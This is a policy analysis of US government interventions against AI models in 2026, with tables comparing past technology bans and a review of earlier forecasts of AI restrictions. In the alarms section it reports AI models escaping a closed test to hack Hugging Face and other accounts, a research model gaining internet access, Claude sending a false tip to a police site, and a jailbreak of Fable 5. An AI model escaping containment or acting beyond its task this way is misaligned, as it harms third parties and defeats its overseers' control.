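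Critics from left and right have called the result licensing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that might be more burdensome than Biden's policy. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration, called it an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks to Politico that PYMNTS quoted. OpenAI had no published standard to meet, and the critics' point is partly that a real licensing system would be better for companies in some ways, since an applicant would normally know the standard and could appeal a refusal.

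Calling it licensing also overstates the system's reach. The delay lasted 13 days, and Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies known to have limited a release because of the government. No similar request to Google or xAI has become public.

In May, Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary review would turn into de facto licensing, and within five weeks that had nearly happened. OpenAI's executives pointed out at the launch that the review framework did not exist yet, so it was not the cause. The GPT-5.6 release fits fairly well with Frazier and Rozenshtein's earlier warning that, without an agreed process, the government would get access through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case.

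### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the review. The White House said on 3 August that it had met the deadline, but would not say what was in the framework or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through it with staff from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and other invited companies.

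People briefed on those meetings described the contents in Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer does not release) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. For the 30-day review, it calls for high-security storage of the model, limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several agencies would carry out the review, and these officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form.

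Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are exempt from the voluntary review. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, report that these models, many of them from China, did not yet match the best American ones. The exemption is odd for security, because a check before release matters most when no later order can recall the weights. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that administration officials told companies that they were considering extending the review to open-weight models.

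Companies that officials did not brief on the secret framework may stay out because they know too little about the process, Semafor reported. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the text published. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed among the unknowns whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

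### The record from July to December 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the first major test of the new process. It was also the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it could potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI had already slowed the release to add safety tests, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The administration also reviewed the model. Altman stressed that the review was voluntary and added "But we of course did it", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

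The phased release began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days. OpenAI kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. Nothing public suggests that officials approved these customers one at a time. The government therefore visibly intervened less with the more dangerous model than with GPT-5.6, probably because OpenAI had added its own limits first. Outsiders cannot tell how many of those limits the company chose freely and how many it adopted to avoid another government request.

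| Date in 2026 | US action | Product | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | Limited release ends | GPT-5.6 | Informal request |
| Late July | Exclusion from civilian agencies, made public on 19 October | DeepSeek | Binding on federal agencies |
| By early September | Review before release | GPT-6 Astra | Voluntary |
| 3 September | Pentagon affirms its ban | Mythos | Binding on military purchasing |

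Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported the Pentagon's statement on Mythos, which continued an exclusion dating from March. The exclusion of DeepSeek was new, but it covered only the government's own computers. As of early December, neither a second export-control letter against a named model nor another request like the one about GPT-5.6 had become public. The government does not appear to have limited OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, both released in November.

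Five months with no known act are weaker evidence because such acts are not always public. The DeepSeek exclusion was not public for nearly three months, and is-informed letters are private by design. A letter that took a popular model offline would be hard to hide, but one that blocked an unannounced launch might never become public.

### Bills that would create a statutory power

Congress is considering several proposals, some of which would make another order more likely and others less likely. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would remove the main legal doubt about the June letter by giving the Commerce Department power over remote access to controlled technology. The bill will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

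The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would place oversight of frontier models in a civilian-led federal framework. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, argued that this work should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus" (Nolan, 2026, in Fortune). The Center for American Progress describes the bill and an AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts at the problem. The think tank wants presidents to have temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possible override by Congress. It also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

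Anthropic has proposed a higher bar for blocking a model. Under a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, the government would have to show a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that it would also have overridden some state laws, and that Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Such a court test would have made the events of 12 June very difficult to repeat, but only if Congress also stopped officials from using export controls for the same purpose.

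Democrats won both houses in the November elections and take control in January 2027. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. The new committee chairs can hold hearings without his approval, demand the unpublished framework, and question officials about any undisclosed requests to companies.

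## What set off each intervention, and which alarms set off none

Governments have acted against individual technology products after a data leak, a war, a failed trade negotiation and a dispute over contract terms. The table lists the cases in the order officials acted. Time to action is measured from the trigger to the first binding act, or to when a request took effect.

| Case | Trigger | Time to action | Instrument | Stated reason | Court result | Time to reversal |
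|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGP, 1993 | Ruling that PGP was not exportable | Unknown | Criminal investigation | Unlicensed export of a munition | No charges | 35 months |
| Kaspersky, federal ban, 2017 | Israeli evidence from 2014 | About 3 years | Directive, then statute | Protecting federal computers | Upheld | Not reversed |
| Huawei, purchasing ban, 2018 | No clear event | – | Statute | Possible spying or sabotage | Upheld | Not reversed |
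| Huawei, Entity List, 2019 | Collapse of trade talks | Days | Export listing | Alleged sanctions violations | None known | Softened within days |
| TikTok, 2020 | No clear event | – | Emergency-powers order | Chinese access to user data | Blocked | 10 months |
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | Leak of user data | 10 days | Privacy order | Unlawful data use, no age checks | Later fine annulled | 29 days |
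| TikTok, 2024 | Hamas attack on Israel | 200 days | Statute | Security risk of Chinese ownership | Upheld | Enforcement suspended after 1 day |
| Kaspersky, sales ban, 2024 | Invasion of Ukraine | 841 days | Commerce ban | Russian jurisdiction | None known | Not reversed |
| DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | Release of R1 | 10 days | Privacy order | Unlawful data use | None known | In force in March 2026 |
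| DeepSeek, South Korea, 2025 | Release of R1 | 26 days | Request | Breaches of privacy law | None known | 72 days |
| Grok, Indonesia and Malaysia, 2026 | Sexualised images | 8 and 9 days | Block | Prohibited or obscene content | None known | 22 and 12 days |
| Anthropic, Pentagon, 2026 | Refusal of contract terms | 1 day | Supply-chain risk designation | Risk of sabotage | One statute's designation unlawful, the other's upheld | Partly, after 27 days |
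| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Amazon's report of a jailbreak | 1 day | Is-informed letter | None in the letter; officials cited the jailbreak | No ruling before it ended | 18 days |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Government's early look at the model | About a month | Request | "Mythos-like" capability | None known | 13 days |
| DeepSeek, US agencies, 2026 | Release of R1 | 18 months | Purchasing exclusion | Data sent to China | None known | Not reversed |

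The PGP entry rests on Zimmermann's second-hand account, and no single event stands out before the Huawei purchasing ban or Trump's first TikTok order.

Most of the differences in speed come from the instrument used. Officials who could act by letter or announcement needed a day, while privacy and communications regulators needed between 8 and 26 days. Congress took 200 days after the attack on Israel to pass the TikTok law, and the Commerce Department's procedure against Kaspersky took more than two years. Measures taken with the quicker instruments also tend to end quickly. Every request, and every foreign block on a chatbot except Italy's ban on DeepSeek, ended within 72 days. Judges cut short only Trump's first TikTok order and part of the Pentagon's sanctions.

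### Four types of trigger

Most of the triggers were cyber incidents, capability disclosures, geopolitical events, or partisan or personal conflicts, and several fit more than one type.

A cyber incident is a breach, leak or theft, and the ChatGPT leak is the clearest example. The theft of classified documents from a computer running Kaspersky's software is another, but it also fits the geopolitical type because Russia had recently interfered in an American election.

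A capability disclosure is news that a product can do something officials had not expected, or had thought its safeguards would prevent. Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 and the government's early look at GPT-5.6 are examples. DeepSeek's R1 again fits two types, because its release showed how strong a Chinese model had become, and officials in Rome, Seoul and Washington objected to where its users' data went.

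Geopolitical events set off the Kaspersky sales ban and the TikTok law, and probably determined the timing of the Huawei listing, so a forecaster who studied only the products would have missed all three. Kaspersky's software worked the same way before and after the invasion of Ukraine, but the invasion gave Russia more reason to misuse it and the White House more reason to act.

Conflict is the clear trigger only for the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. Party politics explains little in the other cases, since Trump and Biden both changed sides on TikTok. Grok fits none of the four types well. Its ability to edit photographs was already widely known, and officials acted because of what users publicly did with it.

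Fable 5 is the hardest case to classify because it fits three types of trigger. The jailbreak was a capability disclosure. Press reports such as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* point to a geopolitical trigger, which would also explain why the letter covered Mythos 5. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) raises the concern that officials can use export controls to discipline companies they consider uncooperative, which would make the trigger a conflict between the government and the company. If the jailbreak drove the order, any company with weak safeguards is exposed, but if the main worry was Chinese access, the useful predictor is a company's list of foreign partners.

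### Alarms that brought no order

A list of interventions can't show what causes them, because it leaves out similar events that weren't followed by an intervention. Seven alarms in 2026 led to no model-specific order, at least at the time.

| Date in 2026 | Alarm | Where the danger arose | What US officials did |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview's hacking ability | Limited release | Warned banks, objected to wider access |
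| July | OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face | Internal test | Briefing, letters, Senate investigation |
| July | Moonshot's alleged copying of Fable 5 | Released product | Public accusation |
| September | OpenAI research model's access to the internet | Internal research | No restriction; voluntary accord with the industry |
| October | Claude's actions on government websites | Internal tests and use | Demand for testimony in an existing inquiry |
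| 1 December | GPT-6 Astra's defeat of a hardened test network | Released model, safeguards off | Nothing public by 5 December |
| 5 December | Encryption weaknesses found by unreleased models | Internal tests | Advice to upgrade, coordinated statements |

Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model, had found thousands of software flaws unknown to the programs' makers, including some in every major operating system and browser, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. On the day Anthropic announced the limited release, a small group of unauthorised users gained access to the model. On 7 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street leaders to the Treasury and urged them to protect their systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s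 New AI* (2026).

At the end of April the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to widen access to Mythos from about 50 organisations to about 120. Officials feared misuse, and they feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many customers without slowing the government's own use. Anthropic denied the shortage and said it was talking to the government about adding partners, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). So the April alarm led to an informal restriction and may have contributed to the June order.

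The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models, did the most obvious damage. Two of OpenAI's most advanced models escaped a closed test and carried out 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to a Hugging Face analysis cited in The Daily Signal's *Trump Reveals if He's Looking at AI Controls*. OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July. A week later it said its models had also compromised accounts on other platforms. The House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) raised this in a letter to the company.

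A White House official said President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (Rozen, 2026). Asked about controls the following week, Trump said, "I don't want to restrict". Congress was more active. Within days Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a "kill switch" bill that would also have the Commerce Department accredit outside auditors, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September and gave OpenAI until 1 October to hand over internal communications.

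That same July, Kratsios accused the Chinese company Moonshot of training its Kimi K3 model on outputs from Fable 5, Fortune (2026) reported. A senior official had just declined to rule out executive action over China and open-source models, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026). No order against Kimi K3 appears to have followed. An is-informed letter would have been the wrong tool because it controls exports from the United States, and Kimi K3 was coming into the country.

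OpenAI paused the training and testing of its strongest models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. During the pause, on 29 September, six companies signed what Trump called a "morally binding" accord on AI safety. The one-page text calls for outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the accord as Washington's response to a run of safety failures, so this incident was not its only trigger.

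In those weeks, officials quietly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until US systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The request did not affect who could buy the models. The UK AI Security Institute published results on GPT-6 Astra on 1 December, so any hold on that model did not last.

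Anthropic reported on 9 October that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In one case a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, and no official restricted the model.

In mid-October, CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, had already subpoenaed both companies. The commission had begun the inquiry in the summer, so Anthropic's October report can't have caused it. The commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later in October.

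In the British results of 1 December, GPT-6 Astra and its successor broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. Four days later, there had been no public response in Washington, but that is too soon to conclude much.

The US government responded to the cryptography alarm. Anthropic and OpenAI had told it about the weaknesses before telling the public, and had consulted it on "what to disclose and when", according to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). The National Security Agency told users to speed up their move to newer encryption, and eight technology companies backed the call. A US official who spoke to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) for *The world is not ending* praised the cooperation between the companies and the government. The companies had also restricted access to the findings, so officials had less to demand.

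In four of the seven alarms, the danger came from models inside a company, so withdrawing a product from customers would not have removed it. This may be the simplest reason no orders followed, but it isn't a complete one. The June letter to Anthropic also covered the company's foreign employees, so Commerce had already claimed a way to restrict models inside a laboratory.

### Severity of harm

The severity of the harm is a poor predictor of government orders. OpenAI's models broke into another company and no order followed, but Commerce took Fable 5 offline over a jailbreak that, by Anthropic's account, exposed only minor and previously known flaws. Anthropic warned in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the same standard would halt essentially all new releases by frontier developers, since no known safeguard resists every jailbreak.

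Officials might reasonably care more about future harm than past harm, but that would not easily explain why they acted against Fable 5 and not GPT-5.5. Both models were available to the public. A worse jailbreak of Fable 5 could have given criminals Mythos's abilities, but GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos on hacking tests. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls* (Arel, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute scored GPT-5.5 at 71% on expert hacking tasks and Mythos at 69%, a difference within the margin of error.

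Severity predicts government intervention better outside AI. The theft of American secrets through Kaspersky's software was serious and probably led to the 2017 directive, though the directive came about three years later.

### A powerful complainant

Commerce acted a day after Andy Jassy of Amazon telephoned the White House. Few people who find a jailbreak have that access. However, *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with the discussions who said Amazon was answering an administration request for feedback. If so, officials were already looking for faults in Fable 5, and Jassy's position mattered less than it seems.

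The other cases mostly count against this explanation. Journalists and ordinary users exposed the faults in ChatGPT and Grok. No outside complainant is known in the GPT-5.6 case, and the government itself was the aggrieved party in the Pentagon's dispute. Hugging Face had much stronger grounds for complaint than Amazon, but it worked with OpenAI on the incident instead of lobbying for a ban. A powerful complainant can speed up an order, but governments have often acted without one.

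### Refusal of an earlier request

Officials may turn to compulsion when a company refuses a request. In the Pentagon case, Hegseth demanded new terms, Amodei refused them, and the sanctions followed a day later. DeepSeek told Italy's regulator that European law did not apply to it, and the regulator banned it within two days of asking its first question. In South Korea, DeepSeek accepted a recommendation, so the regulator did not need to issue an order. OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 and received no letter.

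Whether Fable 5 belongs here depends on the events of one day, and accounts of that day conflict. Administration officials told Cai and Haslett that they had spent a frantic 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source told Lawrence that the company brushed off the government's initial concerns, and an official said Anthropic had claimed that Amodei was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was any retreat and said that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and that the company never refused a fix. According to several of Lawrence's sources, the government had also told Anthropic that this launch would be the first test of Trump's new executive order, so officials may have been judging how the company behaved as much as what it answered.

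Three cases count against the refusal explanation. Italy blocked ChatGPT before asking OpenAI for anything, and OpenAI cooperated as soon as it was asked. Kaspersky offered concessions but was banned anyway, because it couldn't escape Russian jurisdiction. If a source close to Anthropic is right, Anthropic quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked, yet the June letter still covered Mythos 5.

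Refusal also explains only the last step, so it doesn't help a forecaster predict which alarm will lead officials to make a demand. If officials demanded that OpenAI withdraw a model after the Hugging Face breach, that demand has not become public. Officials also have a motive to describe a company as uncooperative after punishing it. Still, once a demand to an American company is public, the company's answer is the most useful thing to watch.

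### Hostility between company and government

Anthropic is the only American AI company whose models the US government is known to have restricted by binding order in 2026, and it had the worst relations with the administration. The best evidence that those relations explain the restrictions is the contrast with OpenAI in July. Anthropic lost two products over a jailbreak, but after OpenAI's models hacked a third party, the president said he did not want restrictions.

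Some offices were much less hostile than others, though. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported that on 17 April the White House described a meeting with Amodei as "productive and constructive". Two weeks later Hegseth told Congress that an "ideological lunatic" ran the company. The Commerce Department, which had not led the fight over military contracts, sent the June letter.

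The October report is the strongest evidence against hostility as the explanation. Amodei was still what Basu calls a "MAGA bogeyman", a hate figure for Trump's supporters, and Anthropic had just admitted that Claude had interfered with government websites. If the administration was looking for a pretext, it had a better one than in June, but it did not use it. Hostility also doesn't explain the GPT-5.6 request, since OpenAI was on good terms with the White House. It may matter mainly because it makes each side doubt what the other says, which makes requests harder to settle.

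### Focusing events and policy windows

Political scientists have two ideas about the gap between an alarm and a government's response. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) describes focusing events, which are sudden, uncommon and harmful events that the public and policymakers learn of at almost the same time. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes policy windows, which are short periods when a recognised problem, a ready solution and a favourable political mood coincide.

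The Hugging Face breach was a focusing event, and it led to a bill, letters and a Senate investigation. The Fable 5 jailbreak was not one, because officials knew about it before the public did. Focusing events therefore predict hearings and bills better than they predict export-control letters. They also precede blocks by regulators such as Italy's and Malaysia's, which can use existing powers to respond to a public scandal.

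Kingdon's idea helps explain how a minor jailbreak could have such a large effect. Mythos Preview had already led a deregulating White House to see AI hacking as a problem. By early May the Commerce Department had agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their strongest models, according to Axios, and Trump signed his order on 2 June. The government also already had a tool it could use, the is-informed letter. A year earlier, Amazon's finding would probably have stayed between the two companies.

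Kingdon's policy window is less helpful for explaining July. On 18 July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described an administration that was dictating which companies got new models. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach three days later, and no order followed. Perhaps the mood had changed after the swift criticism of the June limits reported in *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026), or perhaps officials had no solution to a break-in during a test. Kingdon's theory fits either explanation, so it is easier to apply afterwards than to use in advance. A forecaster should rely only on the parts of a window that are visible beforehand, such as a draft order or an official with an unused legal power.

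### How much so few cases can show

Seven of the cases above include a specific demand or question with a known answer. In four of them the company's answer failed to satisfy officials, and an order followed each time: Anthropic on the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic on Fable 5, DeepSeek in Italy and xAI in Malaysia. Officials and companies settled the other three without an order, over wider access to Mythos, GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek in South Korea. If refusals had nothing to do with orders, the chance of such a perfect match would be

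1 / C(7,4) = 1/35 ≈ 3%,

where C(7,4) is the number of ways to choose which four of the seven cases end in an order.

The match between refusals and orders depends on a disputed telephone call on 12 June. If Anthropic's account of it is right, only three of the seven cases involve a refusal, and one of the four orders came without one. The chance that all three refusals would fall among the four orders by luck is then 4/35, or about 11%, which is four times the chance of a perfect match if the call counts as a refusal. Anyone sorting the cases also knows how they ended, and may be tempted to call an answer a refusal because an order followed. Anthropic accounts for three of the seven cases, so they aren't independent.

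So few cases therefore prove little about rates or fine differences between explanations, but one case can disprove a claim that something always or never happens. A single serious breach that led to no order is enough to show that severe harm does not guarantee an order, and ChatGPT in Italy shows that an order can come without a refusal.

The list of alarms includes only those that became public, and it would miss a secret response like the exclusion of DeepSeek, which was not disclosed at first. Some of the alarms that have set off no intervention may still lead to one. Sixty-six days passed between the Treasury's meeting with the banks about Mythos and the letter that took Mythos's successor offline, and the December alarms were less than a week old on 5 December.

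## What forecasters expected before June 2026

When the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic on 12 June 2026, people had been forecasting US limits on AI models for more than three years. They mostly gave low probabilities to sudden action, and they were mostly right on questions whose deadlines have passed. But very few of those questions covered a private letter to one company, so a forecaster with a good score could still have been surprised in June.

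### Foreign access to AI services

In spring 2023 Metaculus held a two-day workshop with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had just called for a six-month pause in the development of leading AI models. About 20 professional forecasters and experts took part, and an average of five or six answered each question. Their median estimate was a 7% chance of US restrictions on AI APIs by 2027. The question concerned restrictions aimed at AI agents that use a model's API to improve their own software, so an order about foreign customers would not have counted. The forecasters gave US limits on computing power a 10% chance by 2025, or 30% if a "moderate AI catastrophe" came first. Any disaster would have qualified if it led a senior official from one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to voice concern publicly.

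On 17 May 2023 Metaculus opened a question that resembled the June order much more closely. *Will the US restrict access outside the US to some APIs* (2023) covered generative AI APIs and ran until the end of 2025. In December 2024, 48 forecasters put the chance at 22%. By October 2025 it had fallen to 1.9%, with 93 forecasters. No such restriction is known to have been imposed before the deadline. The letter to Anthropic, which fits the description well, came 163 days after the deadline.

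Part of the fall was simply the deadline getting closer. A forecaster who gave 22% with about twelve and a half months left, and never changed their view of the monthly risk, would have been at about 5% with two and a half months left:

1 − 0.78^(2.5/12.5) ≈ 5%.

With its forecast at 1.9%, the crowd had therefore also cut its estimate of the monthly risk by more than half. If that lower rate had continued into 2026, the chance of a restriction by 12 June would have been about 4%. This figure is rough because forecasts so close to zero are imprecise. Forecasters in October 2025 also could not have known about Mythos, which Anthropic announced the following April.

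A companion Metaculus question, *Will the US restrict use of generative AI via API before 2026* (2023), was broken down by who would lose access. In January 2025, 19 forecasters gave 35% to a ban on some entities, 12% to a ban on up to 99 countries, and 7% to a ban, with licences available, on everybody outside the United States. The June 2026 letter came closest to the last of these, since Commerce required a licence for every destination and every foreign person. By September 2025, with 26 forecasters, the chance given to a ban on some entities had dropped to 4%.

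### Exports of the models themselves

Forecasters thought controls on sending trained models abroad were much more likely. In December 2024, 13 people answered the Metaculus question *Will the US restrict transfer of trained AI models before 2026*. They put the chance of a ban on transfers to some entities at 89%, a ban covering up to 99 countries at 85%, and one covering 100 or more at 10%. At about the same time, 73 forecasters gave a 75% chance of yes on another Metaculus question, *Will the US enact export controls for some generative AI software*, which also ran until 2026.

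Weeks later, the Biden administration issued its AI diffusion rule, which required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and largely exempted 18 close allies. On a natural reading, the requirement covered well over 100 countries, an outcome the 13 forecasters had given a 10% chance. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, shortly before companies had to comply.

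Forecasters were still unsure whether the United States had enacted export controls on AI software months after the government published its rule in January 2025. In September, 80 Metaculus forecasters put the probability at 65%. In July, 19 traders on Manifold's copy of the question, *Will the US enact export controls for some generative AI software*, had put it at 80%. The government's actions were known by then, so much of the remaining doubt was probably about whether a rule counted as enacted if it took effect on paper and officials then abandoned it. Another Manifold market, *Will the US implement software export controls for frontier AI models*, which had 23 traders and runs to 2028, stood at 77% even after a commenter argued that the January rule already settled the question.

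The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a crowd forecasting programme run by the think tank RAND, avoided this problem by asking only about new measures. Its question *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls* covered controls on advanced AI chips, cloud access to AI computing, or model weights that took effect between 1 May and 31 December 2025. The final crowd forecast was 5%, and no such controls took effect. The final figure makes the crowd look slightly more accurate than it was, because earlier forecasts were much higher. According to a forecaster's record in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, the consensus was 10% in the middle of December, down 45 points from 9 May, which implies a starting forecast near 55%. A few days after 9 May, the Commerce Department dropped the diffusion rule and promised a replacement, which did not come that year.

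On 4 November 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative opened a narrower question with a later deadline, *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (2025). It covered controls aimed at frontier AI model development that took effect by 31 July 2026. To qualify, a control had to name AI models, weights or training in the text of a regulation and "apply broadly and not be limited to a single country or entity". On 17 December the crowd put the probability at 14%, according to the initiative's *Forecasted Questions*.

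The June letter met neither condition. It named two models from one company, and it was private until somebody disclosed it. RAND presumably excluded measures against single entities because Commerce regularly adds individual companies to its Entity List and sends letters to individual chip exporters, any of which might otherwise have settled the question. The exclusion was sensible for a question about general policy, but it ruled out the kind of letter Commerce later sent. Unless Commerce also brought in a general rule by 31 July, the right answer to the question is no. RAND has since ended the programme and turned the RAND Forecasting Initiative site into a read-only archive, which lists 409 published questions and 298 scored ones.

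### A survey that closed two days before the order

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The ninth survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. One question was when the US, UK or EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030.

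The US government acted two days after the survey closed, but the institute did not count the order because it came after the models' release. Fable 5 had been public for three days. If Commerce had sent the same letter on 8 June, the day before the launch, the question would probably have resolved yes while the survey was still open. Customers would see little difference between a model withdrawn after three days and one never released, but the distinction is more defensible for the institute's purposes, because officials who stop a model before anyone has used it must trust their own predictions of harm.

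Forecasters who expected an early restriction took Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. They named the European Commission's powers under Article 93 of the AI Act, available from August 2026, as the earliest plausible trigger. Those who expected a late restriction argued that companies' restraint makes government action unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate how people deploy and use a product rather than whether a company may release it.

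Each group was partly right. Worry about Mythos led to state action, but the US government acted before the EU had its powers. The sceptics were right about the form of the first binding order, which applied to models already in use, but wrong if they thought this made an order unlikely.

If "by 2028" means by the end of that year, the survey's 25% forecast implies a chance of about 11% a year, or about 0.5% for a qualifying restriction in the 16 days after the survey closed. On the sixteenth day, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The institute wrote that it would watch the news about GPT-5.6 to see whether government action met its criteria. The case meets two of them, since the limit applied to an initial release and officials were worried about the model's hacking ability. But officials only requested the limit, and the White House denied that OpenAI needed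 permission. The 25% forecast has a poor Brier score of 0.56 if a request counts, but the question is still open if only binding acts do.

Another set of answers from the same survey shows how the panel thought a restriction might come about. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event happened at all, there was a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives

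0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 16%,

well below the 50% that the same group gave to a restricted release by 2030. Most of the panel's expectation of a government restriction therefore didn't depend on a disaster coming first.

In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal report that more than 70% of the foreign policy specialists surveyed called a serious AI accident the most likely trigger for change. This differs from the LEAP result, but the two don't strictly conflict, because the Council on Foreign Relations published its results after the June G7 summit and asked about AI governance in general up to 2035. Commerce acted over a jailbreak with no known victims, which fits the LEAP answers better.

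### Statutes, executive orders and bans

Several other questions depended on Congress or a formal presidential order. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* asked whether a federal AI statute would be enacted before 2026. The final crowd forecast was 1%, and Congress passed no qualifying law. In August 2025, forecasters gave a 35% chance that a law, regulation or executive order would mandate safety checks on AI models before 20 January 2029, according to Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025).

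A related Manifold question, *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, covers only 2026. For it to resolve "yes", a new US law or executive order must impose a safety requirement on private AI developers or deployers because of a model's general capability. On 9 May 2026, 34 traders put the chance at 26%. The price had risen about 12 points on the news that the White House was studying a vetting system for new models. In the comments, an automated trader that bought "yes" cited the possible vetting order and a Senate bill on chatbots but did not mention export controls.

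Trump's order of 2 June then made vetting voluntary, and the letter ten days later was neither a law nor an executive order. In July, after two models had gone offline and come back, 820 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* still put the probability at only 21%, which was reasonable under the written rules.

Also on 9 May, ten traders on Manifold's *Will any country officially ban or heavily restrict the use of advanced* put the chance of a national ban or severe limit on advanced AI by the end of 2026 at 32%. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok four months earlier, so the traders evidently didn't think a temporary block on one chatbot was enough to count. The rules leave it unclear whether the June letter would count, because their exclusion of restrictions on "imports, exports, or access to AI chips" could cover all export controls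 or only those on chips.

### A workshop on government control

*The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, by Anderson-Samways and Delaney, describes a 2025 workshop about a more drastic step, a government project to build advanced AI. Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy met for three hours. They followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), in which participants make a first estimate, discuss it with the others and revise it. The organisers then average the revised estimates without asking the group to agree.

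The target was the first AI system that makes research on AI algorithms ten times faster. Participants assumed that somebody in the United States would build it by 2035, and estimated the chance that a government-led project would do so. The average of their median forecasts was 34%, with an average 90% interval from 11% to 61%. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%. The 34% broke down as follows:

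| Form of government-led project | Chance |
|---|---|
| Consortium of laboratories led by the government | 14% |
| Single private contractor | 9% |
| Government laboratory | 4% |
| Nationalisation of a company partway through | 4% |
| Legal compulsion of a company | 3% |

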